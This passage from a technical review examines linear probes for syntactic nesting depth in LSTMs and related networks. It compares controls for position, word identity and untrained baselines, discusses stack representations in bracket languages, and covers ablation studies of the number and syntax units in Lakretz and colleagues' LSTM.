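### Regression on the open-node count

Lakretz and colleagues used an existing language model trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 LSTM units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, 7,200 in total, and labeled each word with its open-node count. From these they selected 4,033 words in 1,303 sentences.

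Their probe predicts the count from the hidden states of all 1,300 units, which are the output vectors of the two layers. It therefore uses the squashed and gated values rather than the context vectors. In Shibata and colleagues' bracketed networks, the output component corresponding to the best counter tracked depth poorly. A regression on all units can still succeed if many of them carry some of the depth information at values where $\tanh$ has not flattened out.

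Overfitting is a serious risk with 1,300 weights and about 3,200 words to fit them on. Ordinary least squares would explain about 40 percent of the variance of an unrelated target by chance. Lakretz and colleagues therefore used an L2 penalty and nested five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn. For each test, they chose the penalty strength by splitting the other four parts again, so the test words influenced neither the weights nor the penalty.

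The R-squared on the test words was 0.85, with a spread of 0.009. The sampled counts run from 3 to 8 in roughly equal numbers, so their variance is about 2.9 and the typical error is $\sqrt{0.15 \times 2.9}$, or about 0.66. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the prediction would give the exact count a little more than half the time. The depth estimate is good, but far less accurate than the nearly exact counters in the bracketed networks. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

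A small set of units had unusually large weights in the regression. The weights averaged close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.079, and Lakretz and colleagues singled out units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average, or beyond about ±0.24. This alone is weak evidence of specialization, since three or four of 1,300 normally distributed weights would pass the same cutoff by chance. The researchers caution that correlations between units make the weights hard to interpret, so they also tested these "syntax units" by switching them off. One of them, unit 1150, follows the link between the main subject and its verb across various sentence constructions, according to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

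### Separating depth from position

In *She said he left*, the open-node count (1, 2, 3, 4) equals each word's position. In the longer sentence about the ecstatic cousins, the count drops at *are*, and its correlation with position is 0.48. A probe could therefore score well on ordinary sentences by tracking position alone.

Lakretz and colleagues avoided this by sampling evenly across positions 7 to 12 and open-node counts 3 to 8. If every position has the same mix of counts, the best prediction from position alone is the overall average, which has an R-squared of 0. The balance can't be quite perfect, because each word adds at most one open node, so the seventh word can't have a count of 8. If the other 35 combinations are equally common, the correlation between position and count is about 0.07, and position explains less than half a percent of the variance.

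Even sampling doesn't separate depth from everything related to it. The number of open nodes is high near the end of a long subject and drops when the main verb arrives, from 6 at *teachers* to 2 at *are*. If a network stored only whether the main verb had arrived and how long ago, a probe might still predict the number of open nodes fairly well. The network would then hold some syntactic information, but much less than a record of how many nodes are open.

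Researchers can control the training data as well. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial grammar whose sentence length and tree depth can be varied independently. But they studied how the networks store grammatical number, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, rather than how they store depth.

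When sampling evenly isn't practical, researchers can measure how much of a probe's score comes from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a transformer will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so position helps predict success. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but breaks every other link between a state and its label. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their counterparts with shuffled labels, so they had learned more than position.

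The same control would work for depth and would require no new sentences. If you shuffled the verb-phrase depths among words at the same position in their sentences, then refitted the regression on the Words network, the drop in score would show how much the regression had learned beyond position.

Similar surface cues affect probes on much larger models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests probes that recover dependency links from the transformers Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and BERT. The probes were more likely to link two words that were close together. In sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, having three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4. For links at depth 10 in natural text, the trained probes did about as well as simple distances between the raw vectors.

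### What the words give away

A probe could also learn the average depth at which each word occurs. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tested how well this would work in *Beyond Decodability*, using static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. A linear classifier on these vectors identified parts of speech with 63 percent accuracy. But a linear regression predicted a word's depth in the dependency tree with an R-squared of only 0.03, so the current word alone gives almost no linear information about this kind of depth. Several words together may give more, and an LSTM's vectors contain traces of many earlier words.

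To separate correlated properties, Shen and colleagues use an "encoding probe", which reverses the usual direction by predicting the network's vector from a list of known features. They remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much less of the vector's variance the probe explains. For BERT, removing the syntactic features worsened the fit even when static word vectors stayed in, so BERT's vectors contain syntactic information that the static vectors don't provide. The syntactic group combined tree depth with parts of speech, dependency labels, position and sentence length, so the result doesn't isolate depth. An encoding probe for an LSTM could put depth in its own group.

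Lakretz and colleagues added word frequency to their regression and found that it made a negligible difference. Frequency is only a rough substitute for word identity, because *of* and *the* are both very common but play different roles in a sentence. A regression from word identity alone would be a stricter test.

The distribution of depths also affects probe accuracy. Jiang probed two models for bracket depth in Python code, where most tokens are at shallow depths. Probes on the input layer were already right 85.9 percent of the time for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 81.6 percent for Mamba-130M, a newer recurrent design. Jiang attributes this high accuracy to the skewed depths. Lakretz and colleagues sampled depths evenly, so their probe could not benefit from such a skew.

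In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) used a stronger word baseline for a related task. For each word, they predicted the labels of the three smallest phrases around it, which they call its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For *left* in *She said he left*, the labels are VP, S and VP. Their baseline always gives a word its most common label. The table compares the baseline's accuracy with that of classifiers on the language model's input embeddings and on its second layer, which was the best of its four layers for all three labels.

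| Label | Most common for the word | Input embeddings | Second layer | Share of baseline errors removed by second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.936 | 47% |
| Parent | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 58% |
| Grandparent | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.786 | 53% |
| Great-grandparent | 0.451 | 0.425 | 0.642 | 35% |

The input embeddings do slightly worse than the baseline, so the improvement comes from the recurrent layers, which combine words. The network stores a good deal of information about the phrases around a word, but less about the great-grandparent than about the two smaller phrases. At this layer, Blevins and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies from an LSTM trained to parse sentences. In deeper layers, the parser's accuracy on great-grandparents rose to 0.718, while the language model's fell to 0.597.

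These results don't show that the network tracks total depth, since a word inside three phrases and a word inside twelve can have the same three labels. The language model has a forward and a backward network, so its vectors contain information about later words. The classifier has a hidden layer of 300 units, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe.

### What untrained networks can do

An LSTM with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its vectors still depend on the words it has processed. A probe with enough training data may learn to infer syntactic labels from those vectors.

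Zhang and Bowman found that classifiers on an untrained LSTM were only 3 percentage points behind those on their best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. When they cut the classifiers' training data to 1 percent, the best language model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained LSTM fell below a baseline that always gives each word its most common tag.

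They suspected that the classifiers had memorized which tags went with which combinations of neighboring words. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighboring word from a vector. These classifiers did better with vectors from the untrained LSTM than with vectors from any trained network, which supports the memorization explanation. Their classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so a linear probe might memorize less.

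Conneau and colleagues included untrained networks in their test of whole-sentence depth, in which a classifier chooses among eight depths. Their encoders are LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions. To get one vector per sentence, the researchers took either the final output vectors or the largest value that each component reached at any word. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers in percent.

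| Encoder's training | Final vectors | Largest values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| Translating into French | 35.8 | 45.7 |
| Translating into German | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Translating into Finnish | 35.2 | 45.8 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 30.2 | 42.7 |
| Writing out parse trees | 46.4 | 54.6 |

With the final vectors, learning to translate adds about 11 points. With the largest values, it adds less than 4, because the untrained encoder already scores 43.1. An average of the word vectors, which contains no information about word order, scores 32.3. Much of what a linear classifier finds here therefore comes from the words and the design of the network rather than from training.

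Predicting the next sentence is the closest of these tasks to language modeling, and with the largest values it scores slightly lower than no training. Conneau and colleagues think the high score for writing out parse trees is probably an artifact, since the same parser produced the training trees and the test labels.

In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) used regressions to predict the maximum depth of spoken sentences from the vectors of speech models. They compared these with similar baselines, which were regressions on the number of words and on an unordered list of the words. They concluded that most of the syntactic information in the speech models is tied to information about words.

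### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* builds control tasks by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In a control task for depth, *cousins* might always get 7 and *of* always 4. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Shuffling the labels across individual occurrences would leave each word without a fixed label to memorize.

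On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have got most of its accuracy on the real task by memorizing words.

Selectivity can also show an effect of training when accuracy barely changes. Linear probes scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained LSTM, but their selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the ELMo probe must rely more on what the network learned, because words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer.

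*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this method, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicts the paper's other results. The proposed explanation is that a network's vectors often contain the word's identity, which completely determines the random label.

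This objection would be especially strong for generated sentences, which usually have a small vocabulary. A regression with 1,300 weights can assign separate values to hundreds of words, so Lakretz and colleagues' probe might do well on a control task even if the network stores real depth. Low selectivity would then show only that the probe could have memorized words. Comparing the R-squared of 0.85 with that of a regression on word identity alone would be more informative.

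### Which controls each study used

| Study | Position or length | Words alone | Untrained network | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibata and colleagues, Words network | No | No | No | No |
| Lakretz and colleagues, open-node count | Even sampling | Frequency only | No | No |
| Blevins and colleagues | No | Most common label | No | No |
| Zhang and Bowman | No | Most common tag | Yes | No |
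| Conneau and colleagues | Balanced sampling, length baseline | Word statistics and averaged word vectors | Yes | No |
| Hewitt and Liang | No | Through the control task | Yes | Yes |

The most important control missing from the open-node regression is an untrained network. An untrained LSTM's vectors mostly reflect the last few words, which may be enough to predict part of the count. At *teachers* in the sentence about the cousins, four of the six open items are the last four words: *cousins*, *of*, *four* and *teachers*. An untrained network might therefore reach a fairly high R-squared on these sentences, though its predictions would be worse when a long phrase had merged into one item or an older item was still open. Running the same regression on a randomly initialized copy of the network, with the same 4,033 words, would show how much of the 0.85 comes from training.

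## Depth compared with the full list of open phrases

Nesting depth is the number of open phrases, without their kinds or the order in which they opened. The strings `( [` and `[ (` both have a depth of 2, but the next bracket to close is `]` in the first and `)` in the second. To predict closing brackets, a network needs the open brackets in order. Computer scientists call such a list a stack, because each new item goes on top and only the top item can come off. Depth is the size of the stack, so a probe can predict it perfectly whether the network stores the whole stack or only the depth.

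### What separate counters lose

Keeping a separate counter for each type of bracket doesn't recover the order in which the brackets were opened, because ( [ and [ ( both leave one bracket of each type open. The same is true of phrases in English. The Penn Treebank uses the label SBAR for a clause introduced by a word such as *that* or *who*.

| Words so far | Open phrases, outermost first | Next to close |
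|---|---|---|
| *The man who left* | S, NP, SBAR, S, VP | VP |
| *She said that the man* | S, VP, SBAR, S, NP | NP |

Both fragments have two open S phrases and one each of NP, VP and SBAR. They therefore have the same nesting depth and the same depth for every category, but their stacks hold the phrases in different orders.

The number of stacks that share the same counts grows quickly. Five open brackets always have a depth of 5, but with two types they can form 32 stacks with only 6 combinations of counts. With 30 types, they can form 24.3 million stacks with 278,256 combinations of counts.

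Shuffled bracket languages can be tracked with one count per bracket type, because each type balances on its own. Tiwari and colleagues and Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed transformers trained on these languages and call the depths they found stack representations. But each of these stacks holds only one type of bracket, so its depth fully describes it.

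### Small LSTMs on two types of bracket

Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two types, requires a network to track the order of the open brackets. Suzgun and colleagues trained four-unit LSTMs on Dyck-2 and Shuffle-2, using properly nested strings from the same grammar for both tasks, so only the right answers differed. After `( [`, a Shuffle-2 network should allow either closing bracket next, while a Dyck-2 network should allow only `]`. The table gives the median percentage of strings on which the LSTMs were right at every position.

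| Task | Training strings | New strings of 2 to 50 brackets | New strings of 52 to 100 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | 100 | 100 | 99.35 |
| Dyck-2 | 35.82 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

The best of ten Dyck-2 runs reached 48.24 percent on the shorter new strings and 1.46 percent on the longer ones. The LSTMs failed even on their training strings, so poor generalization alone does not explain these results.

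However, a string counts as correct only if the network is right at every position. A network that is right at 96 percent of positions, with independent errors, would get only 29 percent of 30-bracket strings right. The LSTMs had probably learned something about which bracket comes next. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the context vectors of one LSTM and thought it was attempting a complicated form of counting.

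The same kind of LSTM made no errors when it only had to predict the last closing bracket of each Dyck-2 string. Exactly one bracket is still open at that point, so a counter for each bracket type is enough to identify it. A network can therefore appear to handle nesting on a test that doesn't require it to track the order of the open brackets.

Later work found that LSTMs can do much better. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) reports nearly perfect results on Dyck languages with several bracket types when the test strings are no longer than the training strings. If the depth is bounded, LSTMs also generalize to much longer strings. Deeper stacks require more numerical precision, so a network with fixed precision can handle strings of any length only if the depth is bounded.

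A network can store the types of open brackets better than their number. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) describes attempts to recover both from the states of LSTMs that had learned to predict closing brackets. The depth estimates were off by 7.04 on average with 2 hidden units and by 1.34 with 50. But when the fourth-to-last bracket was relevant to the prediction, its type could be recovered with less than 1.8 percent error. The error for irrelevant brackets was 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This makes sense, because the right closing bracket depends on the type of the last open bracket and not on how many others are open.

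### How an LSTM can hold a bounded stack

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) worked out how much memory the full stack needs. They studied Dyck-(*k*, *m*), the language of correctly nested brackets of *k* types with at most *m* open at once. The limit reflects how rarely people place clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep. They say a network generates the language if there is a probability threshold that every legal next token meets and every illegal one falls below.

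Their LSTM divides the context vector into *m* slots of *k* components each. An empty slot contains only zeros. A slot that holds a bracket of type *i* has a 1 in its *i*-th component and zeros elsewhere. The outermost open bracket goes in slot 1, the next in slot 2, and so on.

At an opening bracket, the forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the old stack stays. The input gate is 1 only in the first empty slot, which receives the new bracket. At a closing bracket, the forget gate is 0 for the top filled slot, which erases it. The output gate blocks every slot below the top one, so the output vector contains only the top bracket. The gates use this output at the next step to find the top of the stack. The table shows the slots for *m* = 3.

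| Token | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot visible in the output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | empty | empty | 1 |
| [ | ( | [ | empty | 2 |
| ( | ( | [ | ( | 3 |
| ) | ( | [ | empty | 2 |
| ] | ( | empty | empty | 1 |

This version needs *mk* components. Hewitt and colleagues reduce the number by writing each bracket type in binary, which takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits. They store the bits and also their opposites, because otherwise a detector for the code 01 would also respond to 11. A further $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1$ components in each slot help set the cutoff for detection. The total is

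$$m\,(3\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1)$$

For 100,000 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, this comes to 150 components. They estimate that a general method that gives every possible state its own unit would need $10^{20}$ units.

They also proved that no network can do much better. There are $k^m$ ways to open *m* brackets in a row, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. If two of them led to the same vector, the network would make the same predictions after both, and some of these would be wrong. A vector of *d* components with *p* bits each has $2^{dp}$ possible values, so $2^{dp} \ge k^m$ and

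$$d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

With two bracket types, both versions of the LSTM construction use two components per level. A four-unit LSTM like those in Suzgun and colleagues' experiment could hold only two open brackets this way, but the strings in that experiment could nest far more deeply. The lower bound doesn't rule out a more efficient use of four units, since each can hold many bits, but training would have to produce it.

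To test whether training finds a solution with this much memory, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives. They used 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and maximum depths of 3 or 5. After 20 million tokens of training, every LSTM predicted the type of closing bracket with an error below 0.0001, even on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With 128 types and depth 5, there are about 34 billion possible full stacks. The training data could have included at most 0.06 percent of them, so the LSTM can't have memorized a separate response to each one. However, the experiment measured only predictions, so the LSTMs may not store the brackets in slots.

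### What a probe would find in the constructed network

In the version with *k* components per slot, let $s_{j,i}$ be 1 if slot *j* holds a bracket of type *i* and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{depth} = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} s_{j,i} \qquad \text{depth of type } i = \sum_{j} s_{j,i}$$

Both are weighted sums of the context vector's components, so a linear regression would predict them perfectly. It would also predict them perfectly from a network with one counter per bracket type, even though that network couldn't generate the language. Only a probe for the type of a particular open bracket would distinguish the two networks. In the stack network, a linear classifier could identify the bracket in each slot.

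A probe on the output vector could recover the depth but none of the brackets below the top one. The output gate lets only the top bracket through, and that bracket's slot number is the depth. The nonzero component has a value of $\tanh(1)$, or about 0.76, so a regression with weights of $j/0.76$ for slot *j* would give the depth exactly. The depth of each separate type can't be recovered from the output vector, even though the network's memory contains it.

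With the binary code, total depth is still a weighted sum of the context vector's components, because every filled slot contains the same number of 1s. Category depth generally isn't a weighted sum of them. For example, if four labels have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, no weighted sum of the bits is 1 for the last label and 0 for the other three. A linear regression would predict verb-phrase depth imperfectly in such a case, even though the stack determines it exactly.

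Shibata and colleagues' Tag network has 200 components and about 70 labels. That leaves room for only two slots with one component per label, or ten with the binary code, which needs 20 components per slot. The hidden states they observed don't look like a pure version of either encoding. No component ever exceeds 1 in Hewitt and colleagues' construction, but in the treebank networks, the components most related to noun-phrase and verb-phrase depth keep growing as phrases nest. These networks probably do some counting, whether or not they also keep the order of the open phrases.

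### Closing labels in the treebank networks

The networks rarely predicted one closing label in place of another, which is the best evidence that they keep the order of the open phrases. Every open phrase eventually reaches the top of the stack, so a network that always predicts the right label must either store all the labels or compute them from something else.

Recent tokens alone are often not enough. In *saw the man with the telescope*, the prepositional phrase (PP) can belong to the man or to the seeing:

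(VP saw (NP (NP the man NP) (PP with (NP the telescope NP) PP)

(VP saw (NP the man NP) (PP with (NP the telescope NP) PP)

The last 11 tokens are identical, but the next label to close is NP in the first string and VP in the second. To predict the label correctly, the network has to retain information about the extra "(NP" from before those 11 tokens.

But a counter could provide that memory, since noun-phrase depth is one higher in the first string. A network that only counts could then use English grammar to work out the order in which phrases close. After *The man who left*, it can close the VP because it opened most recently. The phrase around a VP is usually an S, so S closes next, and the phrase around that S is an SBAR. Only the main S and an NP are then open, and the NP closes first because the main S has to close last. The network could get all of these labels right with category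 counts, the label that has just closed and some knowledge of which phrases usually contain which.

Shibata and colleagues' conclusion that the network learned the order reasonably describes its predictions, but doesn't show how the network stores that order. Their confusion tables cover only frequent tokens and don't separate phrases that opened recently from those that opened long ago. Probing the context vector for the label of the second or third open phrase, using sentences with the same category depths and recent tokens, would be a more direct test.

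### Reading depth layer by layer

Jiang ran a test of this kind on artificial brackets as a follow-up to his main experiments, which trained four-layer networks to report depth. Those networks have 128-component vectors and train on 50,000 Dyck-2 strings of 40 brackets each. They include LSTMs, GRUs, transformers and Mamba, which updates a recurrent state mostly by linear operations whose coefficients depend on the input.

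Each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector that runs through all the layers, and Jiang probes the stream after each layer. An LSTM layer adds its output vector to the stream, while its context vector stays inside the layer. The scores below are therefore not directly comparable with those that Shibata and colleagues got from context vectors.

The probe is a linear classifier that predicts a depth from 0 to 10. Jiang rescales its accuracy so that 0 is chance (1 in 11) and 1 is perfect.

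| Design | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GRU | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The LSTM's first-layer score of 0.732 corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of about 76 percent. The first layer may still count well, because its context vector could hold an exact count that $\tanh$ and the output gate blur before the second layer recovers it. The GRU, which has no separate context vector, scores higher at the first layer, even though LSTMs are better at counting in theory. Probing the LSTM's first-layer context vector would show whether it holds the count.

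As a control, Jiang gave each string the sequence of depths from another string and fitted new probes. This preserves the relationship between depth and position. Position helps predict depth because, in a string of only brackets, depth is even at even positions and odd at odd ones. Guessing from position alone is right 24.2 percent of the time, and the control probes were right 24.2 to 24.3 percent of the time at every layer. The real probes reached 100 percent, so position can't explain their success.

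The networks themselves did far worse on longer strings. The LSTMs gave the right depth more than 99 percent of the time at the training length, but only 61.6 percent on strings of 120 brackets. Mamba fell to 52.4 percent and the transformer to 37.4 percent. The longer strings still had at most 10 brackets open at once, so greater depth wasn't the cause. Every miscount is visible in Jiang's task, unlike in Suzgun and colleagues' Dyck-1 task.

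### Training on depth or on the top bracket

Jiang then trained two groups of networks on the same Dyck-2 strings, one to output the depth and the other to output the type of the top open bracket, and tested whether a linear probe could recover the type of the top bracket from each group. This comparison covered transformers and Mamba but not LSTMs or GRUs.

The test has to rule out several shortcuts. Jiang used only positions where a closing bracket had just uncovered another bracket that opened at least eight tokens earlier. At these positions, the current token and the position each give only chance accuracy, about 50 percent. But the number of times each token has occurred gives 75 percent, because a type with more open brackets is more likely to be on top. Jiang therefore selected examples that match in all their token counts and in their last four tokens but differ in the top bracket,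 such as these two:

( [ [ ] [ ]

[ ( [ ] [ ]

On such examples, a guess based on counts and recent tokens is right exactly half the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Trained to output | Design | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket | Transformer | 53.0 | 72.8 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Top bracket | Mamba | 57.3 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 100 |
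| Depth | Transformer | 49.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Depth | Mamba | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

The fourth layer feeds directly into the output, so perfect accuracy there is expected in the networks trained on the top bracket. The third layer is more informative, and the two groups of networks already differ greatly there. A linear probe could recover almost nothing about the top bracket from the networks trained on depth, and a small nonlinear probe did no better. The results were similar when Jiang reduced the depth target to two classes, so the difference doesn't come from the number of possible outputs.

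We would expect this from the task, since ( and [ have the same effect on depth and a network that outputs only depth can treat them alike. The result shows that a network can encode depth in a perfectly readable form while encoding almost nothing about which bracket to close.

Shibata and colleagues trained their Tag networks to predict the next token, which is often a closing label, so in this respect these networks resemble the ones trained on the top bracket. The Words network is harder to classify because it never has to output a label, and the kinds of open phrases matter only as far as they help it predict words.

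Jiang's other experiments show that training on a coarse target doesn't always remove finer information. Some networks received four bracket types as input but were trained to output only which of two groups the top bracket belonged to. A probe could still identify the exact type up to 59 percent of the time in transformers and 51 percent in Mamba. Chance was 25 percent, and Jiang had predicted at most 30 percent.

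The contrast between depth and the top bracket also disappeared in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba at the same task accuracy, a probe recovered the top bracket 84 to 85 percent of the time in both. An early comparison had suggested a difference between the two models, but they had reached different accuracies on their task. The clear contrast therefore applies to small networks trained from scratch, and a large language model may retain bracket types even when its task doesn't need them.

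### Probing for every open bracket

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, probed for every bracket on the stack, not only the top one. Their strings had 30 bracket types and a maximum depth of 5. They trained networks to output the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack, or a star if nothing is open. Their own design carries a state from token to token, like other recurrent networks, but updates it five times per token with the same weights. They compared it with an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba.

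Takashiro and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 strings of 10 to 40 brackets, then froze them. For each position on the stack, counting from the top, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the type of bracket there. They fitted the classifiers on strings of the training lengths and tested them on strings of 2,560 brackets. Chance accuracy is 1 in 30.

In the fast-slow network, the classifiers could recover all five open brackets. In the other networks, they mostly recovered only the top one, or did worse the longer ago a bracket had opened. The pattern was similar when Takashiro and colleagues kept the strings short but raised the maximum depth to 10. For this test they refitted the classifiers, with one for each new place on the stack, but did not retrain the networks.

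The target at each step depends only on the top bracket, but the brackets below it become targets later, so a network that loses them must fail when the inner brackets close. The ordinary designs became inaccurate on strings slightly longer than those in training. They had probably lost part of the stack on these strings, but may still have held all of it at the training lengths.

This also explains how the result can be consistent with the much better performance of Hewitt and colleagues' LSTMs. Those LSTMs trained on 20 million tokens and were tested on strings at most twice the training length. Here, the 10,000 training strings contain at most 400,000 tokens, and the test strings are 64 times as long as the longest training string. An LSTM inside the fast-slow loop, with an extra feed-forward layer, performed competitively with the transformer-based versions, so the LSTM's equations don't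 prevent it from generalizing.

The probes could also miss brackets that a network stores. Takashiro and colleagues say only that they probed "hidden states". If that means the LSTM's output vectors, a probe would find only the top bracket even in Hewitt and colleagues' construction, which stores the whole stack.

A similar problem arises if a network stores the stack in the digits of a single number. Hewitt and colleagues describe an earlier proof in which the network divides the number by 2 to add a bracket and multiplies it by 2 to remove one. Suppose there are two bracket types, and the first binary digit after the point gives the type of the top bracket, the second digit gives the type of the one below, and so on. A linear classifier can read the first digit perfectly by checking whether the number is at least 0.5. But the second digit is 1 from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1, so no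 single cutoff can separate the two types. If all stacks are equally common, the best cutoff is right 75 percent of the time for the second bracket and 62.5 percent for the third. Accuracy would keep falling for brackets further down the stack, even though the number stores every bracket exactly.

For networks trained on plain words, the closest experiment to a stack probe is by Blevins and colleagues, who tried to recover the labels of the three smallest phrases around each word. The outermost label was again the hardest to recover. But their model also read the sentence from right to left, so the result doesn't show how much of the list of open phrases a left-to-right LSTM keeps.

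## Whether the network uses the depth it stores

A linear probe can show that a network's vectors contain depth, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by changing the vectors while the network runs and measuring how its predictions change. Shibata and colleagues did not run this test, so the evidence comes from other networks. Lakretz and colleagues switched off the units with the largest weights in their depth regression, and their LSTM got worse at matching verbs to distant subjects. This shows that the LSTM uses those units, but it is weaker evidence that the LSTM uses depth, because depth can stay readable after a few units or directions are removed.

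### Switching off units

In *The boys near the car greet the guy*, the verb has to agree with *boys* rather than the nearer noun *car*. Lakretz and colleagues gave their LSTM the words before the verb and checked whether it assigned *greet* a higher probability than *greets*. They then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units with that unit's output set to zero.

Two units in the second layer stood out. The table gives the percentage of verbs the network got right.

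| Words before the verb | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boys near the car* | 92.0 | 48.0 | Drop under 10 |
| *The boy near the cars* | 87.2 | Drop under 10 | 54.2 |
| *The boys near the car kindly* | 99.2 | 63.7 | Drop under 10 |
| *The boy near the cars kindly* | 91.2 | Drop under 10 | 54.0 |

Unit 776 stores the number of plural subjects, and unit 988 stores the number of singular subjects. Removing either unit has little effect on accuracy when the verb directly follows its subject, or when only one or two adverbs come between them, as in *The boy most probably greets the guy*. In those sentences, the network can use ten other units, which store the number of the most recent noun. With a longer gap, as in *The boy openly and deliberately greets the guy*, removing unit 988 lowers accuracy from about 99 percent to 82 percent. Removing unit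 776 causes a similar drop for plural subjects.

The number units have to keep the subject's number while the network reads *car*, so something must control their gates. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the "syntax units" did this. These are the units with unusually large weights in the regression on the open-node count. They switched off all the syntax units at once and compared the damage with that from switching off 1,000 random sets of the same size.

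| Test sentences | p-value |
|---|---|
| *The boy near the cars* | below 0.001 |
| *The boy near the cars kindly* | 0.011 |
| Sentences from natural text | 0.024 |
| *The boys near the car kindly* | 0.034 |
| *The boys near the car* | 0.052 |

A p-value of 0.024 means that about 24 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage. The syntax units therefore matter more for agreement than most random sets do. A standard correction for running five tests would leave only the two lowest p-values under 0.05, so the evidence is not overwhelming. Lakretz and colleagues also don't report how far accuracy fell, so a reliable effect could still be small.

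The layer from which the random sets were drawn matters too. All the syntax units are in the second layer, which feeds directly into the output. Lakretz and colleagues don't say whether they drew the random sets from that layer or from both. If first-layer units matter less for agreement, including them in the random sets would make the syntax units look more special than they are.

### How unit 1150 controls the number units

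Unit 1150 is the only syntax unit with a clear role. Its cell value rises from the main subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly. It does this when adverbs or a prepositional phrase separate the two, and even when a relative clause with its own verb does.

The unit also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues measured each connection in standard deviations from the average incoming connection.

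| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

The input gate is the first factor in the context-update vector, so almost nothing new is added when the gate is near 0. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0. The number units therefore keep their old value and still hold the grammatical number of *boys* after the network reads *car*. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and its effect on the gates reverses, which lets the number units store a new value.

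This is better evidence of use than the joint ablation, because it traces a path from a syntactic signal to the choice of verb. But the signal is much simpler than depth. Unit 1150 tracks whether the main subject's verb is still to come, and only for one subject.

Such a unit can get a large weight in a depth regression even if it doesn't count anything, because the number of open nodes also tends to rise through a long subject and drop at the main verb.

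The other syntax units had no easily interpretable behavior and no clear interactions with the number units, so we don't know why removing the whole set impairs the network. Switching off unit 1150 alone had a much smaller effect than switching off a number unit, which suggests that other inputs can also keep the gates set correctly.

A more direct test would force unit 1150 to a negative value just before *car* and check whether the number units switch to the singular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes removing information, which tests whether a behavior depends on it, from patching in a different value, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behavior. Lakretz and colleagues removed units and examined connections, but did not patch in values.

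### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

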